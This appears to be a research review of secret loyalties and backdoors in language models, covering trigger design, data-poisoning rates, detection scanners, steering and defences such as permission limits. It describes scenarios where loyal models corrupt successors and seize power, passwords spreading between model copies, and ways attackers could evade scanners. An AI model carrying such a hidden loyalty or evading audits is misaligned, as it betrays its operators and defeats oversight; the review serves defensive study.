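In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) say a model has a secret loyalty when it advances an actor's interests and nobody discloses this to the people who operate, audit or use it. They call that actor the principal, which might be a hostile government or an executive at an AI company.

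*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025 people found that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI, which Musk founded, said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour arose from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If so, nobody installed a loyalty, and the case falls outside the definition of a secret loyalty. But it suggests that a model can favour one person without anyone teaching it a trigger.

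### Activation breadth

Activation breadth is how wide a range of situations sets off the hidden behaviour. The table gives four points on the scale, from narrowest to broadest.

| Hidden behaviour | What sets it off | What the model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Password | One exact string | The string |
| Topic | Any text about a subject, however worded | The subject |
| Narrow secret loyalty | A limited kind of situation that bears on the principal | The situation, and which answer would favour the principal |
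| Always-active loyalty | Any chance to help the principal | The chance, the risk of acting and a suitable act |

Breadth is different from prevalence. The word "the" would be a very narrow trigger, but it appears in almost every conversation. A date is also narrow, but once it arrives, the condition may be met for every input. Conversely, a model with an always-active loyalty might evaluate every input but act on only one in a million.

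Payloads also vary in breadth, which *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls action space breadth. A narrow payload is a fixed output, and a broad one is whatever the model thinks would serve the principal. The payload's breadth can vary independently of the trigger's. A password could switch on an open-ended loyalty, or a model could watch every conversation for a chance to insert the same software flaw.

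### Who has to act after deployment

In a rough research note from January 2026, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought described three attacks as scenarios to guide experiments. They differ in how much work the attacker must do once the model is in use.

If a model's hidden loyalty has no password, nobody has to do anything further for it to cause harm. In Davidson's scenario, AI systems do nearly all AI research, and the loyal model tampers with the development of its successors so that they share its loyalty. Eventually every superintelligent system the company builds is loyal to the same principal, and these systems seize power together.

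If a password switches the loyalty on, an insider has to put it where working copies of the model will read it, perhaps in the company's code or in a system prompt. Copies that read the password then pass it to other copies they work with. Once most copies have switched, they tamper with their successors as in the scenario without a password.

A password that removes safeguards makes the model willing to follow whatever instructions come next, but gives it no aim of its own. This leaves more for the attacker to do, since an insider would have to supply the password and then direct the model to plant a loyalty in future models. Davidson considers this attack much less worrying than either kind of loyalty, but also the easiest to carry out.

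The earlier formula for useful activations treats prevalence as fixed, which would not hold for a password that models pass to each other. Suppose each switched copy shows the password to three others that have not seen it. If 60% of those respond, each copy switches 1.8 more on average, and the tenth round alone adds about 360 copies. If only 30% respond, each switches 0.9 more, and the spread dies out after about ten copies in total, counting the original. Halving the response rate would normally halve the number of activations, but here it prevents the attack from spreading widely.

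Davidson expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research, and he judged that the models of January 2026 fell far short of the necessary ability. This limit concerns the payload, because a password might perfectly activate a loyalty in a weaker model that still couldn't corrupt its successors.

### Giving the model a goal

A secret loyalty is arguably a different threat from a standard backdoor because the attacker specifies only a goal, and the model chooses how and when to act on it. In a standard backdoor, the attacker chooses both the condition and the behaviour before deployment. Even when the trigger is based on meaning, such as any discussion of a certain subject, it leads to a behaviour the attacker picked.

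Pursuing a hidden goal on a principal's behalf requires more of a model than responding to a fixed trigger. The model has to identify who the principal is and what they want, detect opportunities to help, estimate the risk of being caught and choose an action that helps. By the same argument, instilling such a goal probably takes more poisoned data than linking a phrase to an output, because the goal has to generalise to situations that aren't in the training data.

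When this argument appeared online, a commenter objected that models have already learned almost everything they would need. Suppose a model is told in a prompt that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and should act when a person unexpectedly mentions bluebells. It has already learned what the party is, roughly what the party wants and how a secret supporter would behave, and it can recognise when a mention of bluebells is unexpected. Its training text also includes many examples of people with hidden agendas, from advertisers to propagandists. On this view, the poison only has to connect a cue to behaviour that the model can already produce.

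The commenter also pointed to experiments in which narrow training data had broad effects. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) mentions one of these, in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona.

The argument's author conceded that the model would not need to learn who the principal is, but said that knowing how a loyal agent would behave is different from being disposed to behave that way. Imitating a well-known person when a cue appears also requires much less than planning on a principal's behalf across many kinds of work. The author said it is an open question how much harder the loyalty would be to instil.

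The bluebell example is good evidence that a model can act on a hidden aim stated in its prompt, but weaker evidence that training can instil one, because a poisoned model would have to retain the aim without being reminded of it in every conversation. The commenter's argument is also strongest for famous principals. A model knows little about an obscure company employee, so an employee who wanted its loyalty would have to teach it who they were and what they wanted.

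The little direct evidence available supports the author's reply. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with narrow loyalties and found that a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000 training examples to learn, while the loyalty took about 60,000. However, the loyalty's payload was much more complicated than the fixed trigger's, which may account for most of the gap.

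### The price of breadth

A broad change in behaviour has another drawback, which comes from the clean data. Draganov and colleagues trained models on short answers to everyday requests, which a second model had written under instructions to favour a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. They then asked the trained models to name their favourite religion, leader and so on, in 50 wordings, and counted how often the models named the target.

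The strength of the effect varied greatly. With fully poisoned training sets, Qwen3-14B had a success rate of 96% for Reagan but only 12% for Catholicism. After clean training, the rate was 0% for both.

In a further experiment on one model, with Catholicism as the target, the success rate depended on the fraction of the training data that was poisoned. A training set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. In the 250-document result that Davies and Gal report for a rare trigger phrase, success depended instead on the number of poisoned documents.

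The reader's explanation, mentioned earlier, is that clean text almost never contains a rare phrase, so training on it doesn't weaken the model's response to that phrase. But every neutral answer to an everyday request weakens a general tendency to favour Catholicism.

A simple calculation makes the idea more precise. Suppose the training data contains n poisoned examples and N clean ones, and that the condition for the hidden behaviour holds in a share c of the clean examples, all of which show normal behaviour. Among the examples that meet the condition, the share that teaches the hidden behaviour is

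n / (n + c·N)

The share is 100% for any N if the phrase never occurs in clean text (c = 0), and it falls to the poisoned fraction if the condition holds everywhere (c = 1). The table shows the range for 250 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples that meet the condition | Share with 10 million clean examples | Share with 1 billion clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 96% | 20% |
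| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.2% |
| All | 0.0025% | 0.000025% |

If this is right, the near-constant number of documents is a special case, which should fail for a topic that people often write about.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. The two studies differed in much more than breadth, including the stage of training and the kind of payload. Draganov and colleagues' comparison also covers only a doubling of the data, a much smaller range than in the 250-document experiment. And models don't simply reproduce the proportions in their training data, since a fully poisoned set produced a success rate of only 12%.

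Another result from Draganov and colleagues is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't settle it. They combined poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, with either clean answers or poisoned answers to narrow factual questions. The mixture with clean answers was less effective. The clean answers may have counteracted the poison, or the poisoned factual answers may have added to its effect. A better test would keep the poisoned data fixed and vary only the amount of clean data, with separate runs for a rare phrase, a topic and a general change.

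Clean data may also narrow a hidden behaviour instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learned to misbehave broadly from bad examples, such as insecure code. When the researchers mixed in harmless data, the models behaved well in standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the bad examples. An attacker who wanted a model to misbehave everywhere could therefore end up with a backdoor whose trigger they had not chosen.

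A loyalty that rarely changes the model's output may avoid much of this problem. Clean examples contradict a hidden behaviour only where the loyal model would have answered differently. If a model checks every input but acts against its owner in only one task in a million, it would answer nearly all of the clean examples normally, so they would do little to train the loyalty away directly. The calculation depends on how often the loyalty changes the output, so c can be very small even when the loyalty is always active. However, the attacker must then teach the model to recognise rare opportunities, using examples that cannot resemble most of them.

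Later training could still weaken such a loyalty by accident, as it weakened several of the backdoors described earlier. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The loyalty has to last through the remaining three months and any updates the developer makes after release. The post concludes that the attacker would also have to train the model to resist changes to its loyalty, which is a second hidden disposition.

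### When the model chooses the occasion

A model that looks for its own opportunities doesn't need a trigger that someone chose in advance. It judges when to act instead of responding to a fixed condition in its input. But the attacker still gains nothing until the model acts, the action takes effect, and the effect serves the principal.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists three conditions that must all hold at once for catastrophic harm. The model must be loyal in the way the attacker intended, able to hide this, and both capable enough and well placed enough to advance the principal's goals. The post predicts that a loyal model would behave well for a long time and wait until it had enough leverage. If the company retires the model before then, and the model has not already passed its loyalty to a successor, the attacker gains no more than from a backdoor whose password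 was never entered.

Some hidden behaviour can take effect without a fixed trigger. For example, a model might slightly favour one hotel chain whenever people ask where to stay. If a million people ask and the bias changes 0.5% of their choices, the chain gains 5,000 bookings. Nearly every relevant conversation activates the behaviour, so the useful-activation argument puts almost no limit on how often it appears. Each small effect must still be worth something to the attacker. Such a bias is also a broad change, the kind that clean data contradicts most often.

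A model that waits for an opportunity has to classify each situation correctly, which is hard when real opportunities are rare. Suppose a model meets a million situations, of which ten are real opportunities. It recognises nine of them, but wrongly sees an opportunity in 1 of every 10,000 other situations. It will then act about 109 times, and about 100 of those acts will be mistakes. Rare triggers are vulnerable to false activations for the same reason. A capable model could make fewer mistakes by acting only when it was very confident, but it would then miss more real opportunities.

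The model can also be wrong about whom it is serving. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that a principal's interests change, so a loyal model probably needs a way to receive the principal's messages and verify that they are genuine. It might rely on a password, on facts that only the principal should know, or on the principal's writing style. Someone else could deceive the model by faking any of these. A password used to identify the principal would also be a fixed trigger.

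Even a model that correctly identifies its principal has to interpret the instruction to advance that person's interests. It could do what the principal says or what it thinks the principal would want with better information. The principal may also want two incompatible things, or may have changed their mind since the attack. A fixed command doesn't require this interpretation because the attacker has already decided what it does.

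The learned goal may also differ from the intended one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's position in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions. The model might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would make the tampering much more obvious. According to the post, this will probably not be a serious obstacle. It cites *Phantom Transfer* as a case in which the trained preference did not spread.

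In *Phantom Transfer*, the hidden behaviour spread beyond its intended target and trigger. Models trained to favour Catholicism also named related faiths, such as Eastern Orthodoxy, which Draganov and colleagues describe as a generalised shift in sentiment. They also built a version that was meant to favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned, but references to the United States had the same effect, though less strongly. Such spillover would matter little to someone promoting Christianity, but a loyalty to one politician would be nearly useless if it extended to the politician's rivals.

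An attacker who instils a goal therefore faces a version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that attacker and defender can both lose, for instance if the attacker hands power to an apparently loyal model that turns out to have different goals. The post adds that some attackers might accept a 90% risk of this for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. That gamble would be a bad one for almost everyone else, and the attacker's probable failure would not protect them.

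An attacker can test a password thousands of times before releasing a model. It is harder to test how well a model can judge when to act, because the intended situation may not exist yet and the attacker can only simulate it. If the model detects that the simulation is a test, its behaviour there may be a poor guide to what it will do in the real situation.

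## How the choice of trigger affects discovery and defence

An owner who tests a model before using it may come across the trigger by luck. If the trigger occurs in a share q of inputs, and the owner tries n independent prompts of the same kind, the chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a tester runs 10,000 randomly sampled prompts, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is about 10% for a trigger that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 inputs and nearly 100% for one that occurs in 1 of every 1,000. If the trigger occurs in a fraction q of inputs, the tester needs about 3/q prompts for a 95% chance, which is 300,000 prompts for the rarer trigger.

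Discovery also requires the payload to appear and the tester to recognise it. If it appears on half of the triggered prompts and the tester recognises it in a fifth of those cases, the chance of discovering the rarer trigger falls from about 10% to about 1%.

### Common triggers, rare triggers and unrepresentative tests

When an attacker relies on a naturally occurring trigger, a more common trigger activates the backdoor more often, but testers also find it sooner. Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts on a model, and people then use it 10 million times. Suppose also that the trigger is equally common in the test and in use, that it always produces the payload, and that the owner withdraws the model if the test contains the trigger.

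| Trigger appears in | Chance that the test finds it | Activations if the model passes | Expected activations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | 99.995% | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 | 368 |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 | 90 |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |

If N is the number of uses, the last column is N·q·(1 − q)^n. Its maximum is about N/(2.718·n), so testing ten times as many prompts cuts the attacker's best possible result from about 368 activations to about 37. Discovery after release would lower the figures further, especially for common triggers.

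A secret phrase that the attacker plants can be absent from every test and still appear whenever the attacker supplies it. A naturally occurring trigger can also evade tests and still cause harm if it is common among the intended victims but rare in tests. Hu and colleagues' trigger, a file path containing Anthropic's name, would probably turn up far more often on that company's machines than in a public set of test prompts. If it appeared in 1 of every 100 requests there but only 1 of every million test prompts, a 10,000-prompt test would miss it 99% of the time. The company would encounter it about ten times in its first thousand requests.

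The trigger may be the hardware a model runs on rather than anything in the prompt. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by a security company, relies on slight differences in how chips round numbers during a calculation. The same weights stayed dormant on an NVIDIA graphics card and ran a shell command on an Apple computer. A tester who used only NVIDIA cards could try any number of prompts without meeting the trigger condition, while an Apple user would meet it just by running the model. CertiK advises people to audit a model on the hardware where they will run it.

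If a company tests a model on the company's own past requests, with its own software and folders, the trigger will appear about as often in the test as it will in use. This doesn't help if the trigger is a future date or a phrase that only the attacker knows.

### Searching the model's memory for the trigger

A tester can also search for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft announced in February. The scanner uses the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training examples, including the poisoned ones.

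The investigator needs the model's files and has to be able to run it, but doesn't need to know the trigger or have any poisoned examples, training data or clean copy of the model. The method assumes that the model learned the backdoor through fine-tuning on example answers. It has four steps:

1. **Get the model to recite.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes one out from its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words.
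2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps the runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the runs that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate triggers. Biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA in a similar way.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's processing and output change.
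4. **Try the ten best.** The scanner flags the model if one of them makes its answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly alike, or at least doubles the share of insecure programs it writes.

The first step worked because the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the payload.

The score in the third step adds up three signs of a trigger, and a lower total is more suspicious. Leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs, it is

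score = γ·(attention to the candidate) + δ·(unpredictability of the output) + ζ·(log-probability of the normal answer)

The first term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate's tokens. This was low for a real trigger, as if the model handled the trigger almost separately from the question. The output also became more predictable, and the model's normal answer became less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. All the signs were clearest when the payload was always the same. When the payload is insecure code, the output still depends on the request, so the model's behaviour changes less.

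Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that printed a fixed slogan and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 21%.

The clean-model result also applies only to the fixed-output score. For one of the insecure-code models, the candidate that exposed the backdoor was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger. Such code might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, so the false-positive rate for this payload may be higher.

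The scanner missed five slogan models. In three of them, it picked out pieces of the slogan instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments it chose in the second step, which also caused the one miss among the insecure-code models.

A loosely learned trigger is easier to find because the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In two of the Llama models, the successful candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar at the start. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. This would reduce accidental activation and also make the trigger harder for the scanner to find.

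The biggest reservation is that half of the training examples in these experiments contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Poison made up a far smaller share of the training text in the 250-document experiment, and a model might never reproduce anything so rare. The scanner also looks for a repeated string, so it might miss a trigger that is a topic worded differently in every poisoned example.

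Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, partly because such a backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present. The scanner is a counterexample to the claim about traces, because the recited examples are a trace that appears before the investigator knows the trigger.

Their other, stronger reason is that to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary conditional behaviour, such as answering in Spanish on request, an investigator needs some idea of what would be harmful. The scanner's last step relies on such an idea, since it has one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. A different kind of payload might need a new test.

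### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model can be risky, particularly if it can issue commands. Khilar (November 2026) looks for the trigger without running the model. The investigator needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions of it for comparison.

Subtracting the original weights from the suspect's leaves ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular token, ΔW should act unusually strongly on x, the model's internal representation of that token. Khilar measures the size of ΔW·x for every token in the vocabulary and converts it to a standard score:

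z = (size in the suspect − average size in clean comparisons) / (standard deviation in clean comparisons)

Converting raw sizes to standard scores is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The raw token rankings of two unrelated clean models, for example, had a correlation of 0.78. In three cases where Khilar tried both measures, only the standard score identified the trigger.

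Khilar's scoring method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens for the backdoor that responds to "Quartz ledger:". It also ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, which covered two model designs. Khilar settled on the method before inventing these triggers.

The scores can also be used to detect a backdoor without identifying its trigger. With a threshold based on clean models, this test flagged every backdoored model. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned with a lower learning rate than the others. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still flagged every backdoored model.

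These results come from one artificial task and models with no more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, which separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it scored 0.65 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

The scoring method also failed in one test where Khilar played an attacker who knew how it worked. It no longer ranked the trigger first in either of two backdoor designs, although both backdoors worked every time. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, there may also be no clean original model to subtract.

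Finding the trigger this way does not show how to repair the model. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Working without the trigger

An owner who can't find the trigger might still try to disable the backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, open models that someone has altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the download site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Individuals upload most of them, and users have little way of knowing what else the uploader changed.

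The researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal activity. They derived its direction from six questions Anthropic had published for detecting sleeper agents. This push worked no better than pushes in random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but an owner who knew the trigger could filter it out of the input instead.

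Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Attack success rates can mislead too, because a model that responds to the trigger with nonsense no longer produces the payload and so appears repaired. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* counts a repair as successful only if the model gives a good answer. By that standard, one method's success on a Llama-2 model fell from 95% to 46%, and another's from 30% to 1%.

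Triggers that are ideas rather than strings seem even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the payload and searched for triggers such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It can be easier to detect tampering than to find the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes two Llama-2 models that produced harmful answers when given an arbitrary trigger string. Comparing them with a reference model did not recover the string, but the differences were greatest on requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and explosives. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, which would be reason enough to reject either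 model.

Software can also check for signs of a backdoor while the model is in use. According to Khilar, the monitor in *Watch the Weights* (2025) flags 56% to 100% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags at most 1% of others. It can detect only behaviours that appear in the data used to calibrate it, so a trigger that first appears after calibration could go undetected.

### Limiting what the payload can do

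Scanning a model can prevent harm at the earliest stage, by keeping a poisoned model out of use. Other defences are designed for cases where the scan fails, and they act on the payload, whatever the trigger is.

Limited permissions stop a payload from taking effect even after the trigger appears and the model writes its harmful command. For example, one of the *Kerkoporta* payloads deleted a project's files, which an agent with read-only access couldn't do. Caimito's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026), a consultant's blog post, stresses that the limits have to hold when the model makes a harmful request. An instruction in the prompt never to delete anything doesn't meet that standard, because the attacker has tampered with the model that is supposed to follow it.

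Isolation can stop a payload from taking effect or limit what the attacker gains from it. If an agent runs in a container that can connect only to a short list of approved sites, a command to fetch a script from the attacker's address will fail. A command to delete everything in the container will succeed, but the attacker gains little if the container holds only copies. Isolation is weaker when the agent needs real credentials or broad internet access for its work, because the payload can use them too.

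Requiring a person to confirm risky commands also stops the payload from taking effect, but only if that person notices the harmful ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful commands and the backdoored agent issues ten of them. If the reviewer rejects the ones they catch and lets the agent carry on, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the company stops using the agent after the first rejected command, the attack succeeds only if the reviewer misses the first one, a 10% chance.

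A blocked payload is valuable evidence, and a company that discards it loses much of the benefit of the defence. Microsoft recommends monitoring models in use as one of several protections, alongside secure development and testing before release. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating model weights like program code, by auditing them before use and watching for later changes.

### Payloads made of text or faulty code

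Permission limits, containers and user confirmation do much less against a payload that is only text. A chatbot can give a slanted answer without special permissions, and the answer takes effect when someone reads and believes it, which may happen outside any container. Asking the user to confirm the answer doesn't help either, since the user may not know enough to judge it.

Harmful text is easier to stop when it is recognisable on its own. A filter on the model's output can block instructions for making a weapon, whatever triggered them. But a single hotel recommendation doesn't show whether the model favours that chain in general, so the owner would have to compare many answers.

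Permissions and isolation don't stop an agent from writing subtly wrong code, because the code does no harm until a company installs it on a server with access to customers' data. Human confirmation is also a weak defence, because the reviewer sees code that does what the user asked for and may not notice the flaw.

The best defence is to check all code for flaws, whoever or whatever wrote it. If a company's checks caught 80% of the vulnerable programs in CrowdStrike's experiment, the proportion of programs that were vulnerable would fall from 19% to 3.8% without the phrase about Tibet and from 27.2% to 5.4% with it, even if the company didn't know that the phrase mattered. More vulnerable programs would get through if an attacker chose flaws that automatic checks tend to miss.

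### Known attacks outside research

Matsuoka's August review found no destructive attack across many agents, and Microsoft had not seen the Lazarus technique in use by November (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). Neither statement rules out a smaller incident or a different technique, such as a fine-tuned model that leaks one company's files. As of December 2026, these accounts contain no confirmed case of harm from a triggered backdoor outside research, but they don't establish that there has been none.

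Anyone can download a backdoored model. Two of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned came from Hugging Face, but they were built for research and their payload is a harmless slogan. CrowdStrike's findings about DeepSeek-R1 do not confirm that it contains a malicious backdoor.

Criminals have used coding agents in attacks without backdooring a model. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, describes the Miasma worm, which attacked Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. Ordinary AI programming tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, carried out one step of the attack. The worm had already poisoned 32 software packages on 1 June 2026. The attackers tampered with software that developers and their tools already trusted, so they did not need to poison a model and wait for somebody to use it.

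Real backdoor attacks may be rare, because attackers have easier methods and because it is difficult to make a harmful backdoor survive post-training. A lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that they are rare, since victims may not recognise an attack or may not disclose it.

The effect of this evidence depends on how likely a real attack would be to become public. Suppose that someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers have already used harmful backdoors. If such use would have had a 30% chance of producing a confirmed public case by now, the absence of one should lower the estimate to

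0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

If the chance of a public case were only 5%, the estimate would fall to about 49%. The absence of a public case is also what one would expect if there were no successful backdoors, so it is not evidence that attackers are hiding them.

An investigator who catches an agent running a harmful command may be unable to tell whether the cause was a backdoor, prompt injection or a simple error. The most useful test is to give the same input to the suspect model and to a clean copy, many times each. If only the suspect model issues the command, the fault is probably in its weights. This test is possible only if the company has kept the model file and a full record of what the model read.
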